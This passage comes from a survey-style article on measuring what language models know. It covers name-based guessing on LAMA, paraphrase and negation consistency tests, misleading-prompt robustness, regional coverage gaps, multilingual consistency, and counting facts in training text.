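Unlike the name-word classifier, which needed example facts to link "football" with FIFA, a language model has already learned from its training text that people called Giovanni tend to be Italian. It can use that association to answer a question about someone it has never read about. If the guess is right, LAMA counts it as a fact the model knows.

### The quiz about French actors

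*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates the problem with an imaginary quiz. A contestant who claims to know many facts is asked for the native language of the actor Jean Marais and correctly answers "French", but Jean is a typical French name. Asked the same about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, the contestant answers "Italian". It is doubtful that the contestant knew even the first answer. BERT-base gave the same two answers. For three other French-speaking actors, it answered Spanish (Sylvia Lopez), English (Annick Alane) and Albanian (Orane Demazis).

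To measure how much names had helped BERT, Poerner and colleagues deleted the questions with revealing names from LAMA and called the remainder LAMA-UHN, for "UnHelpful Names". A string-match filter removed every question whose answer appears inside the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". It removed 12% of the questions overall, but 81% of those about manufacturers and 75% of those about what a thing is named after.

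A person-name filter targeted subtler name clues in questions about a person's birthplace, place of death, nationality or language. For a question about Jean Marais's language, BERT had to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same sentence with "Marais". If French was among its top three answers for either name, the filter deleted the original question. For the other relations, "city" or "country" replaced "language". The filter removed 58% of the native-language questions, including one about Tommy Nilsson, because BERT linked his surname, though not his first name, to Swedish.

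Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that does not see names. Another system, Wikipedia2Vec, had learned a vector for each Wikipedia page from the words around its mentions and the links between pages. To make these vectors usable by BERT, they fitted a matrix W on the words that both systems knew, by minimising

Σ ‖W a(x) − b(x)‖²

where a(x) is the Wikipedia2Vec vector for the word x and b(x) is BERT's own embedding of it. They then put the converted vector for Jean Marais's page where the name would have stood, and left BERT's parameters alone. About 6% of the questions had no such vector, and for those the model fell back on the name. This version answered "French" for all five actors.

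| Model (Wikidata and Google-RE facts) | All questions | After string-match filter | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-base, vectors in place of names | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |

The second row is a useful control. If the remaining questions were simply harder, both versions should have scored lower, but the one without names lost less than a point. This result doesn't show how much BERT itself had stored, since the vectors add information from Wikipedia. The vector for a French actor probably also lies close to those of other French actors, which would allow a different sort of guess.

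Most of BERT-base's nine-point drop comes from the string-match filter. The person-name filter applies to only seven of the 44 relations, so it hardly changes the average, but it has a large effect on those seven. BERT-base's score fell from 72.2% to 45.8% on native language and from 21.1% to 9.8% on birthplace.

Those lower figures don't give the true amount of stored knowledge either. The question counts imply that BERT-base had answered about 92% of the deleted native-language questions correctly. It may well have stored some of those facts as well as being able to guess them, but the filter deletes those questions along with the ones it could only guess. The filters also miss some clues. They kept all 225 questions about membership of organisations, although the name-word classifier had done well on that relation.

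### What a guesser can score

An invented example shows why the deletions matter. Suppose a test asks where 100 people were born, and all of them were born in either Rome or Paris. Fifty have Italian-sounding names, and 45 of those were born in Rome. The other fifty have French-sounding names, and 40 of those were born in Paris. A guesser who has stored no facts about these people, and answers "Rome" for every Italian-sounding name and "Paris" for every French-sounding one, gets 45 + 40 = 85 right. Always answering "Rome" would get 55 right.

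The guesser makes 15 errors, on the five Parisians with Italian-sounding names and the ten Romans with French-sounding names.

Now suppose a model has stored the birthplaces of a random half of the 100 and guesses the rest from the names. If k is the share it has stored and g is the guesser's accuracy, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)g = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 92.5%

A model that has stored half of the facts therefore scores only 7.5 points higher on the whole test than a model that has stored none. On the 15 people with misleading names, it scores 50 points higher, because there a model can answer correctly only if it has stored the fact. LAMA-UHN relies on this reasoning, though its filters are much cruder. The reasoning assumes that a model uses a stored fact whenever it has one. If the name sometimes overrides the fact, the score on misleading names will underestimate how many facts the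 model has stored.

### A bias or a reasonable prior

The guesser can be defended, since it was right 85 times out of 100 and most people hearing the name Enrico Fermi for the first time would also guess Italy. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues consider this defence in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, and their answer depends on whether the training text contained the fact. If the text never gave Fermi's birthplace, a good model should make an educated guess, and Rome, which is correct, is a sensible one. If the text did give it, a model that relies on the name is not expressing a memorised fact. They tested facts from a knowledge base based on Wikipedia, which their models had been trained on, so they count reliance on such cues as a failure to generalise.

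This rule for deciding what a probe has found is sensible but hard to apply. A birthplace that appears once in billions of words is in the training text, but a model of limited size can't be expected to retain every such fact. If the model loses the fact, its best remaining evidence is the person's name. Checking whether the training text contained the fact also requires access to that text, which many developers do not release.

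The stronger complaint is that a model can state Ceccaldi's native language as Italian without any sign that it inferred this from a surname. The errors are also systematic. In the invented test, nine in ten people with Italian-sounding names were born in Rome, but a model that gives only its most likely answer says "Rome" for all ten. Even if its estimate of the proportions is exactly right, it will be wrong about everyone in the minority, who in real data would often be migrants and their children.

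A question about gender may have no correct answer. The benchmark *GKnow* (2026) includes the prompt "The gender of the nurturing person is?", where the stereotypical answer is "feminine" but the description doesn't determine the person's gender. It labels such prompts separately from factual ones, where a word like "mother" does determine the answer. Researchers can then check whether a model's knowledge of gendered words can be separated from its stereotypes. A guess from "nurturing" is harder to defend than one from "Fermi", because the prompt has no correct answer to guess.

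### Names in later models

Language models can associate a first name with a particular famous person as well as with a nationality. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that GPT2-XL, a next-word model trained on web text, gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8% after the single word "Donald". The probability was 99.0% after a phrase about a CNN report, and still 34.1% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald". The model continued "Marco" with "Rubio" in the news prompt and "Polo" in a prompt about a biography.

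Associating a name with a celebrity can distort a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with the celebrity. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short question-answering templates with slots for two names. When they tested RoBERTa-large trained to answer questions about a passage, swapping the names changed the answer in 9.8% of cases on average, and in 34.6% for "Hillary". Models trained on a different kind of task, with many examples of names used generically, were much less affected.

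More recent researchers have used the same association on purpose. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) predicts a person's nationality by having a language model list famous people with the same name and then taking a vote among their nationalities. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) compares large language models with six systems trained for this task, on 99 nationalities. The language models predicted country, region and continent more accurately, and when they got the country wrong they still tended to name the right region. They did worse on rare nationalities. This is a problem for tests of factual knowledge, because a model that guesses better from names gains more from every question that contains a revealing name.

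Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, looked at the name of the person asking. They took 900 popular first names from 30 countries, opened each conversation with "My name is ..." and asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. A second model judged whether the reply presumed a particular culture, and it agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample of 300 replies. Since replies can lean towards some cultures anyway, Pawar and colleagues subtracted the rate they found when the prompt had no name:

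bias added by the name = share of presuming replies with the name − share without it

When the prompt included a name, the average rate rose from 0.1% to 5% for questions about clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for questions about traditions. The increase was largest for names from Japan, Korea, India and the United States, at 20 to 35 percentage points. The study shows that models infer a background from a name. The questions have no correct answers, so they can't be used to test whether this leads to factual errors.

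The paper's results on shared names do bear on facts. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada as a possible origin but chose another country, often the United States, when they could give only one. Requiring a single answer left out information the models had, as with the Parisians in the invented test. Pawar and colleagues accept that some adaptation to a name is welcome, and they say that separating harmful bias from reasonable inference is a normative judgment as well as a technical one.

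*Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares factual queries containing made-up personal names with the same queries containing real ones, using 50 common names per language. Real names raised accuracy in some languages and models and lowered it in others, with no consistent pattern. This is reassuring for tests in which the name is incidental, but it is weak evidence about questions where the name itself suggests the answer.

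### The language of the question

The wording around the name can carry a stereotype too. A question in Turkish might make a model more likely to name something Turkish, whatever the question is about. Munis, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FIBER* on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each topic, they ranked a list of candidate answers by the probability the model gave each one. They also marked the candidates tied to the country of the prompt's language, such as Ankara and Istanbul for Turkish questions about where a site is. Their bias score is the proportion of marked candidates that reach the top ten.

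The score exceeded 0.5 on 31% of the topics. It was between 0.86 and 0.93 for official languages, capital cities, the original languages of books and the languages that polyglot celebrities speak, and between 0.02 and 0.52 for the other topics. Turkish prompts scored higher than Italian ones on 83% of the topics, though the averages were close, at 0.333 and 0.312.

The high scores are weaker evidence than they look. When the candidates are all languages, Italian is likely to reach the top ten in any list because it is a common answer. Munis and colleagues left English prompts out of the bias score, since English belongs to many regions, so the score has no neutral language as a baseline. Ranking in the top ten is also very different from being the model's answer. The prompt's language can pull a model towards local entities on some topics, but this design does not isolate the size of that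 effect.

Averaged over all models and tasks, mean average precision (a measure of how near the top the correct answers rank) was highest for questions in English, at 38%. It was 32% for Italian and 31% for Turkish.

### Which people and places a model has read about

A model can do worse on some groups without guessing from names at all, because it has read less about them. To measure this, a researcher needs to ask the same questions about every group. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, did so with 11 World Bank statistics, such as population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per head, for about 200 countries. They put the questions to 20 models released in 2023 and computed the error as

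|a − b| / max(a, b)

where a is the model's number and b is the World Bank's. An error of 0 is an exact match, and 0.5 means that one number is twice the other.

The mean error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. It rose from 0.346 for the richest group of countries to 0.480 for the poorest. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions, and the gaps were nearly always far larger than those between random groups of countries. When Moayeri and colleagues tested a model that could search the web before answering, its error fell from 0.416 to 0.231 and its gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. So the model could answer questions about poor countries well enough once it had the figures.

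They suspect that the amount of training text explains the gap but could not confirm it. Neither a country's population nor its total output correlated well with the error, and the World Bank's own tables, which cover both rich and poor countries, were probably in many models' training text. Some of the gap may also come from the measure. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per head and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. The same 0.1-tonne mistake for a country that emits 15 tonnes gives an error below 0.01. Emissions were among the statistics with the widest gaps. A model that has learned only that rich countries have electricity everywhere will also do well on that statistic for all of them, so the test again counts a stereotype as a known fact.

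Other tests found similar results. On the biographical questions in *ADAM* (2025), GPT-4 scored about 65% on the least popular people and over 90% on the most popular. Qwen2.5-7b, a much smaller open model, scored just over 20% on the least popular. *TiEBe* (2025) tested recall of news events with more than 23,000 questions about 23 regions and found substantial regional gaps in every model. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), all the models checked statements from the Global North more accurately than statements from the Global South.

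It is difficult to measure coverage without rewarding guesses. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 recent models what they knew about each of 4,685 people, tools and other entities, giving the name and a short description such as a job and field. A judge model gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could work out from the question. Nationality did not count, so "French" would not have earned credit for Jean Marais. As a control, Li and Shi included invented people, who scored at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented research papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the contents.

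Large differences remained after most guesses were excluded. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12 (about one model in eight recognised them), while ordinary researchers scored 0.40. Among the medallists, those who worked in the United States scored well above those who worked outside the English-speaking world. Li and Shi attribute this to how much named work, such as papers and software, each person has in English text. Their score measures whether models have learned a name, and they say it does not measure merit.

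### Which people and places a test covers

A benchmark's choice of questions can hide a gap in what models know or make one appear. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of facts whose answers are lists, 78% of the questions come from Wikipedia content about North America. The models did best on South America, North America and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia, but a model could fail every question about the other continents and lose at most 22 points out of 100. The scores for those continents are also less certain because they are based on so few questions. South America's high score is hard to explain by the amount of text alone and may depend on which subjects the dataset included.

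Guessing from stereotypes also works better when a test's answers are unevenly distributed, as in LAMA, which includes many native speakers of French. WIKI-UNI removes this advantage by spreading its answers evenly, but it keeps the revealing names. LAMA-UHN removes many revealing names but doesn't balance the answers.

Balancing the groups is not enough if the questions about one group are harder. GAP, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, tests whether a program can tell whom a pronoun refers to, and its makers aimed for equal numbers of men and women. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that GAP still has a mild male majority but is far more balanced than Wikipedia's biographies. GAP's makers also noticed that passages about women sometimes contained more competing names, for example because they gave both a maiden and a married name.

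## Asking the same question in other words

Filtering out revealing names changes which questions a test contains, while another check keeps every question and rewords the sentence around the blank. A knowledge base passes this check by design, because its answers don't depend on how a question is worded.

A language model can also pass a rewording test without having stored the fact. Every version of the question about the actor Jean Marais's native language includes his name, so a model that answers "French" because of the first name can do so each time. Rewording tests are better at catching answers that depend more on the template than on the subject.

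### One fact in several wordings

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, built ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, with 2 to 20 templates per relation. They started from LAMA's own wordings, kept the LPAQA paraphrases that meant the same thing, took more from Wikipedia sentences and wrote the rest themselves. Graduate students who checked a sample agreed that 95.5% of the pairs were paraphrases.

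The test puts a subject into every template for a relation and compares the model's top answers. Models could choose only from the answers that occur in the data for that relation, such as a list of cities for birthplaces. Elazar and colleagues scored consistency on the 31 relations where each subject has one right answer, because in other relations a model can give different answers that are all correct, such as Albania and Bulgaria for a country that borders Greece.

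A relation with n templates gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs of templates, and the score for one fact is

paraphrase consistency = (pairs with the same top answer) / (n(n − 1)/2)

They averaged this score over the facts in each relation and then over relations. Eight templates form 28 pairs. If the model gives one city for seven templates and a different city for the eighth, 21 pairs agree and the score for that fact is 75%.

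The score counts agreement between answers, whether or not they are correct. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, which is correct, "is native to" with Madagascar, and "is a ___-born person" with Luxembourg, so none of the three pairs agree. For the maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss, it answered Nissan once and Renault twice, so one of the three pairs agrees, on the wrong company. It named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings, which is wrong but perfectly consistent.

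The table adds a looser and a stricter way of counting right answers. Any-wording accuracy is the share of facts that a model gets right in at least one wording, and every-wording accuracy is the share it gets right in all of them.

| System | LAMA's wording | Any wording | Every wording | Paraphrase consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 23.1% | 23.2% | 23.1% | 100% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 65.7% | 29.5% | 61.1% |
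| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 60.1% | 22.5% | 56.3% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 58.8% | 23.8% | 52.1% |

With LAMA's wording, BERT-large beats the guesser by 25 points. When a model has to answer correctly in every wording, BERT-large leads by only about six, and RoBERTa-large falls just below the guesser. For about 36% of the facts, BERT-large is right in some wordings and wrong in others.

Even when two templates used the same words in the same grammatical relation and differed only in things like tense or word order, BERT-large gave different answers for about a fifth of the pairs. Consistency also varied by the type of fact, from 44% for company ownership to 92% for capitals.

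### Consistent and wrong

A program can answer consistently without knowing the facts. The guesser scored 100% because a program that always answers "French" never contradicts itself. Even on the facts that BERT-large got wrong in every wording, 48% of its pairs of answers agreed, compared with 65% on the facts it got right in at least one wording.

Elazar and colleagues found another case among versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. The version trained on one million tokens had a consistency of 37.1%, higher than those trained on ten million (29.8%) and a hundred million (31.5%), but its accuracy was the lowest of the three, at 11.2%. It was also a smaller network, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

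They then tried to train BERT-base to be consistent. For each pair of templates n and m, they took the probabilities Q_n and Q_m that the model assigned to the candidate answers, and added the KL divergence between them in both directions,

KL(Q_n‖Q_m) + KL(Q_m‖Q_n)

to the quantity that training reduces. They combined this with ordinary fill-in-the-blank training on the same facts, using three relations, and tested the result on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and every-wording accuracy from 27.3% to 33.2%. When they dropped the fill-in-the-blank training, consistency jumped to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, well below the guesser's 24.4% on those relations. The model had learned to give the same answer whether or not it was right.

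### Negation and misleading words

Rewording a question can also change its meaning, and then the answer should change too. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's templates. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", at probabilities of about 61% and 74%. On relations where each subject has one right answer and many subjects share it, BERT-large gave the same top-ranked answer with and without the negation 45% of the time. One version of ELMo did so 89% of the time.

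Negated prompts are a harsh test of factual knowledge, because a negated sentence has many true completions and people seldom write such sentences. BERT-large sometimes gave a reasonable answer, completing "Lexus is not owned by ___" with Ferrari. But it completed "Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of ___" with Paris, where he did die. Kassner and Schütze conclude that the models mostly link the subject to a word that often occurs with it and ignore the "not".

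To test whether BERT could learn negation, they trained it from scratch on invented sentences such as "x is good" and "x is not bad", using 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. For 30% of the subjects, they included only the positive or only the negative sentences in the training text and held back the others for testing. BERT reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen and about 20% of the held-back ones. After further training on labelled true and false sentences, it classified every test sentence correctly. The further training taught it a new task, so this result shows only that the network could learn the distinction with explicit labels.

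In a second test, Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. They called these words misprimes. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT-large answered "talk". On the relations with one right answer shared by many subjects, its accuracy dropped from 100% by the following amounts:

| Word placed before the question | Drop in points |
|---|---|
| A random word | 22.1 |
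| A right answer to another question of the same kind | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT-large itself had ranked highly | 59.9 |
| The same highly ranked wrong answer, then 20 neutral sentences | 41.2 |

Adding a highly ranked wrong answer before birthplace questions from Google-RE eliminated nearly all the correct answers. Kassner and Schütze argue that a person would ignore the added word. But a program that predicts text has more reason to use it, since a word that has just appeared in a passage often appears again.

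Later models have the same weakness. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, asked 12 open models which country a place is in. Vicuna-7b, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, got 73.3% right. Putting a wrong country before the question lowered its accuracy to 16.7%, and putting the right one there raised it to 99.7%. It scored only 34.9% when it had to complete a sentence instead of answering a question. Another model, BLOOMZ-1b1, judged 99.9% of false statements correctly but only 0.1% of true ones, because it answered "false" almost every time.

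Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence, in *Illusions of Confidence?*, that such failures need not come from missing facts. They selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one example, the model had reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading messages in which other agents agreed on Palis. The model failed to hold on to its answer, though switching isn't obviously foolish, since agreement among others is ordinarily some evidence.

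They also found that facts held up better when the model could answer related questions. Under one round of pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy dropped by 17.6 points on the 35% of questions where it did best on related facts, and by 28.8 points on the 35% where it did worst.

### Larger models and looked-up answers

Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form ...*, asked whether greater size or access to documents would make models consistent. They first removed duplicates from ParaRel, such as the SNES-CD, a game console prototype listed once with Sony as its maker and once with Nintendo. They dropped the official-language relation entirely because it had so many duplicates, which left 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

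They tested four sizes of LLaMA, a model from Meta that predicts the next word. They also tested Atlas, which searches for passages, here from Wikipedia, and reads 20 of them before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Paraphrase consistency | Every wording right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 65B | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, without passages | 41% | 60% | 24% |
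| Atlas-base | 80% | 74% | 42% |

Making LLaMA nine times larger raised its consistency by four points. Giving passages to Atlas-base, which has only 330 million parameters, raised its consistency by 14 points and its accuracy by 39. The comparison is loose because the models learned from different text and Atlas was not designed to work without passages.

Atlas's search step usually returned somewhat different passages for different wordings of a question, with about half in common. To test whether this caused the inconsistency, Hagström and colleagues gave the model the passages found for one wording when it answered the others. Consistency rose from 74% to 79%, and accuracy stayed at 80%. About one pair of wordings in five still got different answers when the model was reading the same passages, so those disagreements can't come from differences in what it had looked up.

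Some of the disagreement comes from the test. All the models were less consistent on templates that produce awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh." In 12 of the 30 relations, the permitted answers also overlap in meaning. A model that gives Glasgow as a birthplace in one wording and Scotland in another may be right both times, but its answers count as a disagreement.

### Other languages

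Most of these tests are in English. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, translated ParaRel's templates into 45 other languages with five translation systems, and native speakers reviewed samples in 11 of the languages. They compared answers to different wordings within each language. Multilingual BERT was 53% consistent in English, the same as English BERT, and 43% consistent on average across all the languages.

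Japanese had a relatively high consistency of 52%, but its accuracy was only 15%, and the model often repeated one frequent wrong word whatever the template. When Fierro and Søgaard counted only the pairs that agreed on the right answer, Japanese dropped to 10% and became one of the worst languages. Removing the full stop also changed consistency, raising it from 46% to 51% in Chinese and lowering it from 55% to 52% in Japanese.

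*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) found that how well a model's answers agree across languages depends on the language family and the script. One likely reason is that the model fails to connect two forms of the same name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that answers rarely agree across languages when the model can't match the names, and that prompts which help it match them also improve agreement. If so, the model may well store the fact but fail to retrieve it when a question in another language spells the subject's name in an unfamiliar way.

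Training for agreement across languages raises the same problem that Elazar and colleagues met in English. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on the right answers gave the highest accuracy on similar questions but not the highest consistency. A method called DCO improved consistency most, but the gains did not carry over to answers that the model wrote freely. The gains from a form of reinforcement learning that pooled rewards across languages carried over best, including to languages outside the training set.

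### Hundreds of tries at each question

ParaRel has fewer than nine templates per relation on average. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, built a far larger set, MyriadLAMA, from the questions that remained after Poerner and colleagues removed those with revealing names. They wrote five templates for each of 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and used human reviewers to remove poor results. The final 4,100 templates, combined with alternative names for the subjects, give about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 questions, or about 260 each.

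The BELIEF testing procedure draws prompts at random, scores the model and repeats this 50,000 times. It measures average accuracy, how much the score varies between draws, how consistent the answers are, and how far the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. For Llama 2 7B, the best and worst draws were 26 points apart. When each question came with four solved examples in the same template, the gap fell to 3 points, average accuracy rose from 33.9% to 66.2%, and consistency rose from 12.7% to 41.6%.

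Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much a model could recall under the best conditions:

| Llama 3 8B | Average over templates | Best template for each relation | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Four examples in the same template | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

Average accuracy more than doubles with examples, but any-wording accuracy hardly changes. This fits the idea that examples help the model produce answers it could already reach in some other way. Zhao and colleagues treat the last column as an approximate upper limit on the facts the model holds.

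It would be a mistake to read that limit as a count of stored facts, because more wordings also mean more chances to guess. If a model with no stored fact has a probability p of guessing right in each of n wordings, and the guesses are independent, its chance of being right at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that has a 1% chance of guessing correctly on each of 260 independent attempts has about a 93% chance of being right at least once. The true effect must be smaller because models tend to repeat themselves, so their guesses are far from independent. But many of these questions have few plausible answers, such as countries or languages, and a test that allows 260 attempts at each will count some guesses as knowledge. Every-wording accuracy, which requires a correct answer to all the wordings, can instead understate what a model knows, because one clumsy template can exclude a fact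 that the model gives correctly everywhere else.

### Thirteen models and validated paraphrases

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models that wrote their answers freely. Two of their four benchmarks are mathematics tests. The other two concern facts: SimpleQA has short questions with obscure answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, and a separate classifier checked that each version implied the other. People who judged about 1,250 of the pairs agreed with this filter 92% to 98% of the time. The models always gave their most probable answer, to rule out random variation.

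Average accuracy usually differed by 0 to 5 points between the original wording and the paraphrases, but the answers to individual questions changed much more. For up to 23% of the questions, the label of the original answer differed from the most common label among the paraphrases. Up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained at least two different labels. These maxima come from small models in the Qwen 3 family. On TruthfulQA, 23.1% of Qwen 3 1.7B's labels changed, but its accuracy stayed at 16.9% because the gains and losses cancelled out.

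Faghih and colleagues describe such changes as flips between correct and incorrect answers. On the factual tests, however, there is a third label, for questions that a model did not attempt. Their flip rates make it possible to separate the cases. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, 38.3% of the original answers were right, and paraphrasing lost 11.3% of those and gained 7.2% of the rest:

0.383 × 0.113 + 0.617 × 0.072 ≈ 8.8%

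So of the 13.9% of labels that changed, about 8.8 points involved a right answer. The other 5.1 were changes between a wrong answer and no attempt. The same calculation gives very different results for other models:

| Model and test | Labels changed | Involving a right answer | Between wrong and not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 13.9% | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
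| Qwen 3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 21.8% | 1.1% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 9.1% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 23.1% | 11.4% | 11.7% |

Qwen 3 1.7B got only about 1% of SimpleQA right, so it had almost no right answers to lose. Nearly all its instability there was in whether it attempted an answer. That matters to a user, but it isn't evidence that the model's knowledge changes with the wording. Even the third column includes changes from a right answer to no attempt, and a user would much rather have no answer than a wrong one.

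GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording and 25.0% in every wording, compared with 38.3% in the original wording. On TruthfulQA, it answered 85.7% correctly in at least one wording and 58.5% in every wording. Faghih and colleagues call success in at least one wording "latent" capability and success in every wording "reliable" capability. They argue that one correct answer is strong evidence of knowledge, because a model answering freely is very unlikely to find the right answer by chance.

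The SimpleQA results suggest that lucky guesses add little when a question is reworded. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly in at least one wording, so extra attempts helped little when a model knew few of the answers. On TruthfulQA, the same model went from 20.4% on the original wording to 43.1% in at least one wording, and some of that gain may come from guessing between a popular belief and its denial. Better models also make better guesses, so the low SimpleQA score for Qwen 3 0.6B doesn't rule out some lucky guesses among GPT-4.1's correct answers.

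Letting models reason in writing first made them more stable on average across the four tests. On SimpleQA, however, reasoning made four of the six sizes of Qwen 3 less stable. The largest model changed 20.5% of its labels with reasoning and 15.0% without.

Faghih and colleagues also had seven models paraphrase each question themselves before answering. Six got more SimpleQA questions right, but often by attempting many more. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's right answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and its wrong answers by only 0.2.

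The strongest model they tested on facts was GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, more than a year before the study appeared. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the best current models are.

### Detecting what a model does not know

An assistant that could tell when it lacked an answer could decline instead of guessing. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six methods for detecting this give stable results. Two measure confidence, one from the probability of the answer and the other by asking the model for a figure. A third trains a classifier on the model's internal states. The other three ask the model whether its answer was right, ask whether it needs more information, or add "none of the above" to the options.

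Zhao and colleagues applied the methods to multiple-choice questions, then repeated the test after adding spaces, introducing a typo, shuffling the options or putting one solved example first. Let A₁ and A₂ be the questions that a method says the model knows before and after the change, and R₁ and R₂ the ones that it says the model does not know. They computed

|A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂| and |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|

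and took the harmonic mean of the two, which is 1 when the verdicts are identical and close to 0 when either set hardly overlaps. Shuffling the options brought it as low as 0.27. With one solved example, the method that asks Mistral-7B whether it needs more information scored 0.04. The example showed "no" as the reply, and the model probably copied it.

A method's verdict on whether a model knows an answer can stay the same even when the answer changes. The method based on answer probabilities scored 0.97 for consistency on Mistral-7B when a solved example was added. But among the questions it classified as known both with and without the example, the model's answer changed for 32%.

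The methods also contradicted each other on the same model and questions. For Mistral-7B, asking for a confidence figure and adding a "none of the above" option led to the same verdict on 54% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, but on only 7% of those in HellaSwag, a set about everyday situations. Two coin tosses would agree about half the time, so the 7% can't be noise. The methods reject questions at very different rates, and one evidently accepted most of the questions the other rejected. Larger models did not reliably help, as some methods were less stable on a 70-billion-parameter model than on one with 1 or 3 billion. MMLU and HellaSwag test reasoning as well as recall, so these figures may not carry over exactly to plain questions of fact.

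### Storage, access or understanding

When BERT-large gave Adriaan Pauw's birthplace as Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg, it may never have stored the fact. Amsterdam is a good guess for a Dutch-looking name, and the template may favour large cities. BERT-large may instead have stored the fact in a way that only "was born in" could retrieve. Or it may have misinterpreted "is native to", a phrase writers often use of plants and animals, many of them from Madagascar. The three answers are consistent with all of these explanations.

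Some of the experiments narrow down the cause of inconsistent answers for a whole set of questions. Atlas gave different answers even when it read identical passages, which suggests the cause was how it processed the question and the text. Four solved examples more than tripled Llama 2 7B's consistency without containing the answer to the question being asked, so in many of its earlier failures the model must have failed to recall the fact or to follow the task. Neither result identifies the cause for a particular fact. Hagström and colleagues accept this limit, and add that a model may produce a fact in some settings without there being a clear boundary between facts it represents and facts it doesn't.

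Adding more templates would not settle whether BERT has stored Pauw's birthplace. It would help more to know whether the training text ever mentioned it, how many times, and in what words.

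## Counting facts in the training text

A few groups publish their models' training text, so researchers can search it for mentions of Adriaan Pauw. EleutherAI trained its GPT-Neo and Pythia models on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes. BigScience trained BLOOM on a collection called ROOTS, and the Allen Institute for AI releases the training text for its OLMo models. Researchers can count how often a fact appears in such a collection and check whether the model answers questions about common facts better. But they don't control how often each fact appears, so common facts may also differ from rare ones in ways that nobody has measured.

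### What a count includes and misses

Researchers usually count how often a fact's subject and answer appear together, because no program can pick out every sentence that states the fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts every sentence that contains both. This method counts "Dante was exiled from Florence" as a mention of his birthplace but misses "He was born in Florence" unless a program first works out who "he" is. Counting whole documents catches more sentences like the second one but also includes many more irrelevant ones.

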